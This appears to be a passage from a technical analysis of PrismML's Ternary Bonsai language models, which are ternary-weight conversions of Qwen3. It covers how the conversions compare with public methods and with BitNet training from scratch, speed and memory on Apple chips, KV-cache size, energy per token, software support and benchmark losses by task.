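The converted models beat the BitNet models in all three sizes, and Wang and colleagues describe this as a 100,000-fold reduction in training tokens. The figure is correct for the conversion step, but it leaves out Qwen3's own training, which according to Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as the BitNet models had. It also counts each of CAT-Q's million tokens once, although CAT-Q goes through them 60 times and so processes about 63 million. The comparison is good evidence that converting a strong existing model takes far less training than building a ternary one from scratch, but it gives little indication of which approach would produce the better model from the same data.

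The loss relative to Qwen3 is still large, at around 10 points. Guessing scores about 35%, and the ternary 8B model keeps 73% of the original's margin over that score, the 4B model 66% and the 1.7B model 61%. Larger models generally lose less. Qwen3-32B fell by 5.2 points and Llama 2 70B by 3.8. Some models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token are exceptions, including the largest in the study, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 that fell by 10.5 points.

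More calibration text would probably help. The 4B model averaged 48.4% with 32 samples, 57.1% with 512, and 58.8% with 1,024, so its average was still rising at the largest number tested. These gains give developers a reason to use more data, which makes the boundary between calibration and training less sharp.

The same experiments offer some support for PrismML's group size of 128. The 4B model averaged 57.3% with one scale for every 64 weights and 57.1% with one for every 128. Its average fell to 56.1% with groups of 256 and to 55.1% with a single scale for a whole row or column. At least with CAT-Q, groups of 128 therefore get nearly all the benefit of groups of 64 with half as many scales to store.

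TWLA combines rotation with an extra offset for each row, so the three values are no longer symmetrical around zero. It is designed mainly to let the model use 4-bit numbers for its intermediate results as well as ternary weights, which can speed up calculations on suitable hardware. With ternary weights alone, its published average for Qwen3-8B is 62.05%, against 69.09% for the original model.

Malik and colleagues repeated that conversion and got 62.00%. They used TWLA's own components and the same model, so their result confirms that the published figure is reproducible but doesn't independently test the idea. On eight tests they chose themselves, the 8B model's score fell from 72.4% to 64.6%, with the largest loss on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. With the same settings, the 4B model kept 70% of its margin over guessing, compared with 79% for the 8B model. They ran each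 conversion only once, and two sizes are too few to establish a rule, but the smaller model's greater proportional loss agrees with the CAT-Q results.

In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, an earlier report, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) found that the model's average over ten scores fell from 64.5% to 54.7% after conversion. The converted weights average 1.641 bits each, slightly more than 1.585, because the method gives the most important 3.5% or so of them a second ternary value to correct the error left by the first. The report also explains why such a low bit count can mislead. The converted weights make up only 81.6% of the model, the embeddings and output head are still at 16 bits, and the 1.641 figure leaves out the scales and offsets.

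The packed 8B model from the September report takes 8.85 GB (8.24 GiB), or about 8.6 bits per weight. The embeddings and output head account for 2.5 GB of this. At 1.64 bits per weight, the converted matrices would need only 1.4 GB, so most of the rest must be scales, offsets and codes that the format doesn't pack tightly. Ternary Bonsai's file is 2.18 GB, a quarter of the size. PrismML is clearly ahead on storage, at least, because its format has one scale per group, no offsets and no large exceptions.

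Malik and colleagues also found that a more complicated format can be fragile. They first saved the converted 8B model as ordinary 16-bit numbers, then tried to recover the ternary values by fitting a simple three-level pattern. The fit missed the offsets and second values, and the perplexity rose from about 13 to 18,477, which made the model useless. They solved the problem by saving the ternary values during the conversion. The 16-bit version of Ternary Bonsai doesn't have this weakness because each group contains only three different numbers.

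These scores don't show whether PrismML's method is better or worse than the public ones, because the five CAT-Q tests don't overlap with the six benchmarks in PrismML's announcement. PrismML's benchmarks include writing code and following instructions, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one.

### Models trained as ternary from the start

Instead of converting a trained model, developers can use ternary weights throughout training. In April 2025, Microsoft released its largest public model trained this way, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as leading 16-bit models of its size. The following month, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-E in two sizes, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. The institute also published the weights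 from before the final rounding so that others could continue the training.

These models are trained with the straight-through estimator, as in quantization-aware training of a finished model, but they start from random weights. They never come to depend on fine distinctions between 16-bit numbers, so training doesn't have to remove that dependence. Their designers can also change the layers to suit ternary weights, as Microsoft did when it added extra normalization steps to BitNet. PrismML had to use the layers that Alibaba had designed for 16-bit weights.

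The main argument against training from scratch is the computing time it takes. Zhao and colleagues report that a later version of BitNet took more than 10,000 GPU hours, while CAT-Q converted even the 235-billion-parameter model in 60 hours on eight GPUs, or 480 GPU hours. A middle course is to retrain a finished model briefly. Tequila, a method from 2026, does this with about 10 billion tokens, 1/400 of the number used to train BitNet b1.58 2B4T, though its developers tested it only on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

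Cost also limits the quality of a ternary model trained from scratch, because few organizations can afford to match the data and instruction training behind a model like Qwen3. A converted model starts with the benefits of that training and loses some of them in the conversion. As long as companies like Alibaba continue to give away strong models, conversion has a large advantage, particularly for a small company.

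### What PrismML's method probably involves

PrismML's files contain one scale per group and nothing else, so the finished models don't use TWLA's offsets or second ternary values. They run as ordinary Qwen3 models, so they can't depend on the software rotating the inputs of each layer. PrismML could still have merged a rotation into the weights beforehand, since this would leave no trace in the layer structure. PrismML's conversion method must also handle the embeddings and the output head, which Malik and colleagues left at 16 bits.

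Several clues suggest that the method includes training, not just calibration. PrismML said it trained the 1-bit 8B model on Google's TPUs, and its documentation refers to a training approach for that model. In *Bonsai support (AVX2, generic)*, ikawrakow (2026), a developer who designed many of llama.cpp's low-bit formats, measured a perplexity of 16.3 for the 1-bit 4B model and argued that calibration alone could not achieve this at 1.125 bits per weight.

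That opinion has some credibility because of ikawrakow's experience, but it concerns the 1-bit models, which are harder to make than ternary ones. Also, ikawrakow at first thought that PrismML had trained the 1-bit models from scratch, like BitNet. When another user pointed out the connection to Qwen3, ikawrakow replied "Well, then I don't know", but maintained that calibration was not enough. Training a finished Qwen3 model further with 1-bit weights would be consistent with both the Qwen3 connection and ikawrakow's view of calibration.

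bopi-bot, on the other hand, calls the 1-bit conversion "post-training", on the grounds that the base is the standard Qwen3-8B. This doesn't follow. Quantization-aware training can start from a finished model just as well as calibration can, so knowing the base doesn't settle which of them PrismML used.

A later release provides better evidence that training plays a part in PrismML's work, though for a different model. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, from November 2026, announces large improvements in coding and tool use over Bonsai 2, with the same Qwen3.8 base and the same size. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop*, reports that the number format was also the same and that the additional training had changed. Rounding the same base model to the same format would not have taught it new skills. But the announcement is consistent with PrismML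 either training the 16-bit model before converting it or training the ternary weights directly.

The company's academic research is less helpful for understanding the conversion than one might expect. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025), co-written by PrismML's chief executive, Hassibi, appeared five months before the company's launch. It studies a simplified network in which only the last layer learns and every other layer has random weights. It proves that reducing those random weights to one bit does not lower accuracy on new data as the network becomes very large.

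Part of the reason is that the last layer is trained on the earlier layers' outputs, so it can adapt to their 1-bit versions. In Qwen3, by contrast, training has already adjusted the weights in every layer. The theorem also excludes the last layer, whereas PrismML converts the output head too. The result makes it more plausible that very coarse weights can support an accurate model, but it doesn't show how to convert an existing model to them.

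PrismML most likely starts with a finished Qwen3 model, uses some kind of calibration to choose initial ternary values and scales, and then trains the model with those weights in place, probably with the original model as a teacher (distillation). Each of these steps is standard, and together they would explain the known facts. However, there is no direct evidence of distillation, and PrismML has not published how many tokens it used, what text it chose or how it dealt with the gradient problem. Its proprietary contribution could be a new algorithm or a well-tuned combination of known ones.

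Outsiders could narrow this down by rounding Qwen3-8B to ternary values themselves and counting how many match PrismML's published weights. Almost complete agreement would suggest that PrismML changed little beyond the scales. Less agreement would be harder to interpret, because long training, GPTQ-style error compensation and a merged rotation would each change many of the values.

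## How the models run: speed, memory and energy

On an M4 Pro, an Apple laptop chip, Ternary Bonsai 8B generates about 82 tokens per second, roughly five times as many as a 16-bit 8B model. It is faster because the chip moves less data, but the chip still does about as much arithmetic. The model therefore processes a prompt hardly any faster than the 16-bit model, and its speed advantage shrinks as the text gets longer.

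### Writing text

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch nearly all the weights from memory, and it uses each weight only once. It can't keep the weights near its processing units between tokens because the fast storage there holds only megabytes of data. The chip can multiply and add much faster than its memory can deliver weights, so the processing units are idle most of the time.

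Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling on writing speed. For the M4 Pro it is 273 GB/s, according to *Key Findings*, a page of community benchmarks for Apple chips. Dividing this by the size of the weights gives the largest possible number of tokens per second:

- 16-bit original: 273 / 16.38 = 17
- ternary, GGUF file: 273 / 2.18 = 125
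- ternary, MLX file: 273 / 2.30 = 119

PrismML measured 16 tokens per second for the 16-bit model and 83 for the ternary MLX version, which is 5.2 times as fast. The 16-bit model runs very close to its maximum possible speed, while the ternary model reaches only 70% of its own. If the ternary model came equally close to its maximum, it would be about seven times as fast as the 16-bit model.

The time per token shows where the rest goes. The table includes the 1-bit model, whose figures come from PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*.

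| 8B model in MLX | File | Time to fetch the weights | Measured time per token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.38 GB | 60.0 ms | 62.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Ternary | 2.30 GB | 8.4 ms | 12.0 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 1-bit | 1.28 GB | 4.7 ms | 7.6 ms | 2.9 ms |

All three models spend around 3 milliseconds per token on something other than fetching weights. This is a twentieth of the total time for the 16-bit model but almost a third for the ternary one. These times are approximate, particularly for the 16-bit model, whose speed PrismML rounded to a whole number. The calculation also ignores two smaller effects. Chips don't sustain their full rated bandwidth, which makes fetching slower than calculated, but the model needs only one row of the embeddings per token, so it fetches about 8% less than the whole file.

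Unpacking the two-bit codes probably takes up part of the 3.6 milliseconds, but the 4B model's speed suggests that it isn't the main cause. The 4B model generates 133 tokens per second in MLX, or one every 7.5 milliseconds, and fetching the weights takes 4.1 milliseconds of that. The remaining 3.4 milliseconds is close to the 8B model's 3.6, although the 4B model has only half as many weights to unpack. Both models have 36 layers, so most of the extra time seems to depend on the number of layers. In each layer the chip has to start a series of separate operations and wait for one to finish before the next can begin.

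This kind of delay matters even more on chips with faster memory. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, PrismML found that its ternary 27B model generated text almost as fast as the 1-bit version, even though it fetched about 1.9 times as much data per token.

A more compact file format would recover some of the lost speed. At the ideal size of 1.75 GB, fetching the 8B model's weights would take 6.4 milliseconds instead of 8.4, raising the speed to about 100 tokens per second if unpacking took no longer.

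Speed also depends on the software. In llama.cpp, the ternary 8B model generates 76 tokens per second on the M4 Pro's graphics processor (GPU), and the 1-bit model generates 85. The 1-bit model is only 12% faster there, despite having about half the data, whereas in MLX it is 58% faster. PrismML published the two sets of figures a few weeks apart, so different software versions may account for some of this gap.

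The speed-up is smaller against the 4-bit versions that most people run. At 4.5 bits per weight, a 4-bit version would take up about 4.6 GB. Each token would take 17 milliseconds for fetching the weights and 3 for everything else, or about 50 tokens per second, so the ternary model would be about 1.7 times as fast. PrismML measured the two on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, where the 16-bit model doesn't fit. The ternary 8B model wrote 27 tokens per second and a 4-bit version wrote 14, which makes the ternary model 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up on the phone is nearly as large as the reduction in file size, probably because the phone's memory is slower and fetching weights takes a larger share of the time.

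### Reading a prompt

When a model reads a prompt, it already has all the tokens and can process them together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for hundreds of tokens, so bandwidth matters much less and the limit is how fast the chip can calculate.

PrismML's tests use a prompt of 512 tokens. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight in the layers, or 7 trillion operations for the whole prompt. In MLX, the ternary 8B model processes 460 tokens per second, so the prompt takes 1.1 seconds. Fetching the weights from memory takes less than 1% of that time. For the 16-bit model, fetching takes 60 milliseconds out of 1.2 seconds, so shrinking the weights could save at most about 5%.

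The measurements are consistent with this. In MLX, the ternary model reads 6% faster than the 16-bit model, which reads 434 tokens per second. In llama.cpp, the ternary model is slower, at 455 tokens per second against 490, presumably because unpacking the weights adds work. Either model would take more than 20 seconds to read a 10,000-token document before starting its answer.

The next table shows the speeds PrismML reports for all three ternary models on the M4 Pro, in tokens per second. "Processor" means the chip's CPU cores without the GPU.

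| Model | GPU, reading | GPU, writing | Processor, reading | Processor, writing | Writing speed-up over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 455 | 76 | 146 | 32 | 5.2 times (MLX) |
| 4B | 826 | 120 | 226 | 56 | 4.8 times (MLX) |
| 1.7B | 2,088 | 229 | 508 | 123 | 3.8 times (llama.cpp) |

The speed-up is smaller for the smaller models because fixed delays make up a larger share of their running time. The 8B model's figures also show that memory bandwidth does not always limit how fast a model generates text. On this chip the CPU cores and the GPU share the same memory, yet the CPU cores generate text less than half as fast as the GPU. At 32 tokens per second, they fetch about 70 GB of weights per second, a quarter of what the memory can deliver. Either the cores cannot fetch data from memory any faster, or unpacking the weights and calculating with them slows them down.

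### The claim that ternary weights need no multiplications

Supporters of ternary models often say that they replace multiplication with addition. Ma and colleagues named this as one of the main advantages of BitNet b1.58. Multiplying by 1 leaves an input as it is, multiplying by −1 changes its sign, and multiplying by 0 removes it. For a group of weights with scale *s*, the contribution to the output is

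s × (sum of the inputs with weight +1 − sum of the inputs with weight −1).

For example, eight weights might be +1, 0, 0, −1, +1, −1, 0 and +1, with a scale of 0.05 and inputs of 2, 5, 1, 3, 4, 1, 7 and 2. Adding the inputs with weight +1 and subtracting those with weight −1 gives (2 + 4 + 2) − (3 + 1) = 4. The only multiplication is by the scale, which gives 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. With one scale per 128 weights, a row of 4,096 weights needs 32 multiplications instead of 4,096, and the whole 8B model needs about 59 million per token instead of 7.6 billion.

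Some multiplications remain even in theory. The activations (the numbers that pass through the model) stay at higher precision, and attention multiplies them by one another when it compares queries with keys and computes a weighted sum of the values. To produce each new token, the 8B model does about 295,000 of these multiplications for every earlier token, so after some 26,000 tokens attention alone takes as many multiplications as all the weights of the 16-bit model.

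Today's chips gain nothing from skipping multiplications. Their circuits multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, so an addition alone takes just as long. In discussing its 1-bit models, PrismML acknowledges that no chip has circuits made for such weights and that the current gains come from software on general-purpose hardware.

That software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. llama.cpp's *metal : add TQ2_0 support* describes a kernel for one of the program's older ternary formats on Apple GPUs. It uses ordinary floating-point operations, calculates some sums in advance and applies the scale outside the innermost loop. The advance sums make sense because a format with the codes 0, 1 and 2 allows the kernel to rearrange the calculation:

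Σ s(q − 1)x = s(Σ qx − Σ x).

The second sum includes only the inputs, so it is the same for every row of the matrix and the kernel needs to calculate it only once. In the example, the codes are 2, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 2. The first sum is 29 and the second is 25, so their difference is again 4. A kernel built this way still multiplies each input, but only by 0, 1 or 2.

*Adding IQ2_TN for use with ternary models* (ikawrakow, 2024) explains that, on ordinary processors, the ternary formats in llama.cpp instead pair the weights with inputs rounded to 8 bits. On ARM chips, compilade's code then uses dot-product instructions, which multiply several pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the products in one step.

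For long prompts, a kernel may not calculate directly with the packed weights. *GGUF kernels*, the page for a package of llama.cpp's routines, describes direct calculation only for a small number of inputs at a time. For larger numbers, the package's developers recommend unpacking the matrix and multiplying it normally, which takes as many multiplications as the 16-bit model. The claim that ternary weights avoid multiplication is therefore nearly true mathematically, but it explains none of the speed-up that PrismML measured. A chip with ternary circuits could benefit from avoiding multiplication, especially when reading prompts.

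### The KV cache

Ternary weights do not shrink the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

Its size follows from the dimensions in PrismML's *Bonsai 8B*. The model has 36 layers, and in each layer every token has 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token needs

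36 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes,

or about 147 KB. The cache would be four times as large if each of the 32 query heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens in parallel, had its own keys and values. In this design, four query heads share one set.

| Tokens in the text | KV cache | Ternary weights (GGUF) plus cache | 16-bit weights plus cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.2 GB | 3.4 GB | 17.6 GB |
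| 16,384 | 2.4 GB | 4.6 GB | 18.8 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 7.0 GB | 21.2 GB |
| 65,536 | 9.7 GB | 11.8 GB | 26.0 GB |

The cache outgrows the ternary weights after about 15,000 tokens. At the maximum of 65,536 tokens, it is more than four times their size. The ternary model then needs a little under half as much memory as the original, compared with less than a seventh for the weights alone. PrismML's *Bonsai Demo* gives memory estimates for the 1-bit 8B model that are consistent with these figures. They rise from 2.5 GB at 8,192 tokens to 10.5 GB at 65,536, although the weights are only 1.15 GB.

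PrismML gives the model's native context limit as 16,384 tokens and extends it fourfold, to a maximum of 65,536, with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's information about each token's position in the text.

PrismML says an iPhone app can use about 6 GB of memory. Within that limit, the 8B MLX file would leave room for at most 25,000 tokens. The 4B model has smaller weights but needs just as much cache per token, because it has the same number of layers, keys and values as the 8B model. At the 4B model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 4.8 GB and the weights about 1.1 GB.

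A long text also slows the model down, because it has to read the cache for every new token. oMLX's *Bonsai-8B1bit*, a page on a site where Mac users publish speed measurements, reports a test of the 1-bit 8B model, which has the same cache as the ternary one, on an M5 chip. Writing speed fell from 62 tokens per second with about 1,000 tokens of text to 27.5 with 16,000 and 9.3 with 64,000. Memory use rose from 2.5 to 15.9 GB. The cache accounts for about 9.5 GB of that increase, so the program must have used the remaining roughly 4 GB for other purposes.

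On the M4 Pro, reading a full cache would add at least 35 milliseconds per token. The ternary model would then generate at most 21 tokens per second and the 16-bit model at most 10, making the ternary model about twice as fast instead of five times as fast.

Software can compress the cache separately. At 4 bits per number, the full cache would shrink to about 2.4 GB plus scales. PrismML describes this compression as nearly lossless for its 27B models, but that may not hold for the smaller ones.

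### Energy

*Ternary Bonsai*, a website that summarizes the launch, reports that the models are roughly three to four times as energy-efficient as 16-bit models. PrismML measured 0.415 milliwatt-hours (mWh) per token written for a 16-bit 8B model on the M4 Pro. The ternary model would therefore need between 0.10 and 0.14 mWh per token. A 500-token answer would use about 0.06 watt-hours instead of 0.21.

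PrismML's detailed figures are for the 1-bit 8B model:

| Device and software | 1-bit, per token | Comparison model, per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | 0.074 mWh | 0.415 mWh (16-bit) | 5.6 |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | 0.091 mWh | 0.471 mWh (16-bit) | 5.1 |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | about 0.068 mWh (estimate) | about 0.143 mWh (4-bit, estimate) | 2.1 |

The 1-bit model uses less energy per token than the 16-bit one because it generates each token much faster, even though the Mac draws more power while running it. Multiplying energy per token by speed gives about 35 watts for the 1-bit model and 24 watts for the 16-bit one. These figures cover only text generation. The energy saving on processing a prompt is probably much smaller, since the amount of calculation and the time it takes hardly change.

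The phone figures are weaker evidence than those for the Mac because PrismML estimated them with the power profiler in Xcode, Apple's software for developers, instead of measuring them with a meter. Its page for the ternary 8B model has the same warning about phone power. If the estimate is right, the 1-bit model draws about 11 watts at its full speed of 44 tokens per second. A phone would quickly get warm and might slow down, so a short test may overstate the speed in a long conversation.

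### Speeds that users measured

Users of oMLX have also tested the ternary 8B model, one on a basic M4 with 10 GPU cores and another on an M5 Max with 40. The speeds are again in tokens per second.

| Chip | Reading, 1,024 tokens | Writing after 1,024 tokens | Writing after 4,096 tokens | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 236 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 2.9 to 3.3 GB |
| M5 Max | 2,762 | 158.9 | 124.9 | 2.9 to 3.4 GB |

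The results are consistent with PrismML's own. The M4's memory bandwidth of 120 GB/s limits the MLX file to 52 tokens per second, and the user reached 77% of that. On both chips, adding 3,072 tokens of text slowed writing by about a fifth and increased memory use by 0.4 or 0.5 GB, as the KV cache arithmetic predicts. Writing is four times as fast on the M5 Max as on the M4, but reading is almost twelve times as fast, which is further evidence that the two tasks depend on different properties of a chip.

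When the M4 wrote four texts at once, it produced only 20% more tokens in total than with one text, and the M5 Max produced 46% more. If fetching weights were the only limit, one fetch could serve all four texts and the total would rise almost fourfold. The software may fetch or unpack the weights again for each text. If so, a server that handles several users at once would need better kernels to get the full benefit of the small files.

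The model is also usable without a modern GPU. vinpix reports that a version of the 8B model converted to llama.cpp's TQ2_0 format runs at 12 to 14 tokens per second on a low-end desktop's Ryzen 3 PRO 4350GE processor, which is faster than most people read.

### The software that runs them

PrismML's *Formats & Runtime Support* explains that a program without kernels for the packed format either fails to load the file or expands the weights. The standard version of MLX had suitable kernels from the start, but the GGUF files needed PrismML's fork (modified copy) of llama.cpp. In July 2026 the fork had ternary kernels for ordinary processors, Apple GPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but not yet for AMD GPUs or for Vulkan, an interface that works with many makes of graphics chip. The main version of llama.cpp could run the 1-bit models, but MLX needed a fork to run them.

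llama.cpp's developers have since added ternary support to the main version. By August, *llamafile v0.10.5* announced that llamafile, Mozilla.ai's packaged version of llama.cpp, could run PrismML's ternary 27B model after an update from the main project. In October they also merged support for Bonsai 2, which requires the software to rotate the inputs of the layers. According to PrismML, older versions that recognize the file format but lack this step load a Bonsai 2 model and produce gibberish.

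The April models have not fully benefited from this, because the 8B file uses groups of 128 while the main version uses groups of 64. In August, PrismML was still directing users of that file to its fork, although PrismML could convert the file without loss, as it did for the 27B model. Users can also run vinpix's converted versions in unmodified llama.cpp.

The 8B download page's ready-made commands for programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp select the wrong file, so anyone who copies them downloads the 16-bit version, which is 16.38 GB. Apps like Ollama and LM Studio also each include their own copy of llama.cpp or MLX and can run only the formats that copy supports.

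PrismML's *try online* lists ways to use Bonsai without setting up any of this software. One version runs in a web browser through WebGPU, a standard that gives web pages access to the computer's graphics chip. The browser downloads the model and runs it entirely on the user's machine. On iPhones and iPads, the app Locally AI runs Bonsai models on the device. *Ternary Bonsai 8B bonsai tq f32 MLC* is a separate, experimental browser version of the ternary 8B model. It needs a modified copy of WebLLM, a program for running language models in web pages.

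## Benchmark scores, and what was lost from Qwen3

Ternary Bonsai 8B averages 75.5 points on PrismML's six benchmarks, which is 95% of Qwen3 8B's 79.3. The 4B model keeps 92% of its original's score, and the 1.7B model keeps 88%. In all three sizes, scores for general knowledge and for calling software functions drop clearly, while some others hardly change.

### The tests

PrismML ran every model on an Nvidia H100 with the same settings and scoring. It used EvalScope, a program that puts benchmark questions to a model and marks the answers, and vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. The six benchmarks are:

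- **MMLU-Redux:** multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to chemistry, in a corrected version of the older MMLU test.
- **MuSR:** multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as murder mysteries, in which the model has to combine several clues.
- **GSM8K:** school mathematics problems in words that take several steps to solve.
- **HumanEval+:** 164 short programming tasks in Python, which the test program marks by running the model's code.
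- **IFEval:** instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas.
- **BFCL:** requests that the model must turn into calls to software functions, with the right function and the right inputs.

Identical settings matter because prompt wording and marking rules can shift a model's score by several points. The comparison between Bonsai and Qwen3 is therefore more reliable than a comparison with scores published elsewhere. But the download pages don't include error margins or indicate whether PrismML switched on Qwen3's optional reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

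Small differences may be due to chance, especially on HumanEval+, where a gap of 4 or 5 points is only seven or eight tasks. MMLU-Redux has thousands of questions, so a 10-point gap is certainly not due to chance.

### The 8B model

The table includes three competing 16-bit models with similar parameter counts: RNJ 8B from Essential AI, Ministral 3 8B from Mistral, and Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

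| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | Ternary Bonsai 8B | 1-bit Bonsai 8B | RNJ 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 83.0 | 72.6 | 65.7 | 75.5 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| MuSR | 55.0 | 56.2 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 77.4 | 73.8 | 84.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 87.1 |
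| BFCL | 81.0 | 73.9 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 | 38.4 |
| Average | 79.3 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 70.9 |

MMLU-Redux and BFCL account for more than 70% of the points the ternary model lost. Its small gains on MuSR and IFEval are well within the range expected by chance, so they aren't evidence that compression improved anything.

Users might notice a bigger change than the 95% retention figure suggests. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 gets 17% of the questions wrong and the ternary model 27%, which is about 60% more wrong answers. The loss is a good deal larger than the average suggests for factual questions, but very small for school mathematics.

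PrismML points out that the ternary model ranks second in this comparison, but that ranking depends heavily on BFCL, where Olmo 3 scores poorly. Without BFCL, Olmo 3 averages 77.4, ahead of the ternary model at 75.8 and RNJ at 75.5. Ternary Bonsai still performs about as well as good 16-bit models of its parameter count, which is impressive for a 2.18 GB file.

Moving from 1-bit to ternary weights helped most on the benchmarks where the 1-bit model had lost the most from Qwen3. It added 8.2 points on BFCL and 6.9 on MMLU-Redux, but only 2 on IFEval, where the 1-bit model had kept nearly all of Qwen3's score.

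### The 4B and 1.7B models

Each cell in the next table gives the 16-bit Qwen3 score, then the ternary score. The scores come from PrismML's download pages for the three model sizes.

| Benchmark | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 83.0 → 72.6 | 79.8 → 69.7 | 66.8 → 52.9 |
| MuSR | 55.0 → 56.2 | 57.4 → 45.1 | 50.1 → 50.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.1 → 90.5 | 83.1 → 74.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 82.3 → 77.4 | 74.4 → 78.7 | 57.3 → 51.8 |
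| IFEval | 81.5 → 81.8 | 80.0 → 72.1 | 70.3 → 70.1 |
| BFCL | 81.0 → 73.9 | 78.9 → 67.8 | 71.8 → 51.0 |
| Average | 79.3 → 75.5 | 77.1 → 70.7 | 66.6 → 58.5 |
| Retention, ternary | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Retention, 1-bit | 89% | 81% | 75% |

Smaller models lose more on average with both ternary and 1-bit weights. Wang and colleagues found the same with CAT-Q, Intel's public conversion method. A likely reason is that larger models have more weights contributing to each ability, so rounding errors in some of them do less harm.

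The results on individual tests are less consistent. The 8B and 1.7B results suggest that the models can still follow instructions and reason about a story after conversion, but the 4B model loses 7.9 points on IFEval and 12.3 on MuSR. Guessing on MuSR scores a little over a third, so the 4B model loses more than half of its margin over guessing. It also solves seven more tasks on HumanEval+, which could be chance. PrismML may have converted the models differently, since it hasn't disclosed whether it used the same data and amount of training for each size. MMLU-Redux and BFCL are the only tests on which all three models lose 7 points or more.

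PrismML claimed in its announcement that all three models outperform most leading 16-bit models in their parameter classes. The 8B table supports this, but the ternary 4B model beats only two of the four 16-bit models on its download page, Gemma 3 4B (67.9) and Llama 3.2 3B (64.4). It trails Ministral 3 3B (73.2) and Qwen3 4B. The 1.7B model beats four of the five models PrismML chose to compare it with, but those four have only 0.6 to about 1.2 billion parameters. The fifth, Qwen3 1.7B, is the same size and scores 8 points higher.

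Converting the 8B model to ternary weights also lowers the average score more than switching to Qwen3 4B would. At 16 bits, Qwen3 4B averages 77.1, compared with 75.5 for the ternary 8B model. The argument for Ternary Bonsai therefore depends on how much memory it needs to reach that score.

### Whether facts suffer more than skills

The MMLU-Redux score may have fallen because facts are harder to preserve than procedures. A model can't work out the year of a treaty, so it has to store that year, which it may have seen only a few times in training. Addition, by contrast, follows one method that appeared in millions of training examples. Many weights probably contribute to it, and errors in some can cancel out.

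Tasks that test procedures also give the model more to work with than tasks that test facts. A MuSR story contains all the clues, and on GSM8K the model can write down each step and build on it, but for most MMLU-Redux questions it has only its memory. Retraining after rounding would widen the gap, because almost any text exercises grammar and common reasoning, but a modest amount of text mentions few of the rare facts the model once knew.

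BFCL doesn't fit this explanation well, since the request normally describes the available functions. A more likely cause is that function calls have to be exact. If the model chooses the right function but gets one input wrong, the whole call is wrong. In tasks with several calls, an early mistake can make later calls wrong too.

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) examined which abilities survive ternary conversion in a much smaller model. They converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 752 million weights, by quantization-aware training on 72.4 million tokens, leaving the embeddings at 16 bits, and named the converted model Cloe. Their main result covers only the ten of 29 benchmarks on which Cloe did clearly better than guessing. On those, it kept 77.1% of the original's score on average. They concluded that the conversion had destroyed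 much of the model's specialist knowledge but left a good deal of its common sense.

PrismML's retention figures include points a model would also get by guessing or by always giving the most common answer. The last column of the table, calculated from PrismML's scores, excludes those points.

| Test | What it covers | Original | Cloe | Score kept | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
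| QASC | easy science facts | 37.3% | 31.3% | 84% | 73% |
| SciQ | easy science facts | 66.0% | 54.7% | 83% | 71% |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 39.7% | 34.0% | 86% | 64% |
| RACE | reading | 38.3% | 34.0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 69.0% | 60.7% | 88% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 47.3% | 37.3% | 79% | 48% |
| SWAG | common sense | 59.3% | 42.0% | 71% | 45% |
| ARC-Easy | easy science facts | 55.7% | 38.7% | 69% | 33% |
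| SST-2 | positive or negative reviews | 88.0% | 59.3% | 67% | 21% |
| AG News | topics of news stories | 66.0% | 36.0% | 55% | 18% |

By this measure, Cloe kept only about half of the original's ability on average, and the order of the tests changes. It kept the most on two tests of simple science facts. It lost the most on judging the tone of a review and the topic of a news story, which require hardly any stored facts. Several of the margins are small, so the percentages are rough, but they don't support the idea that the model keeps common sense and loses facts.

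The main evidence for lost knowledge is a separate experiment on MMLU. Cloe's answers were useless because it chose "A" for 98.6% of the questions, so the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the correct answer from the numbers in the model's final layer. If the knowledge remained in Cloe but didn't show in its answers, the probe might find it. The probe was right 43.8% of the time for the original model and 26.2% for Cloe, compared with 25% for guessing.

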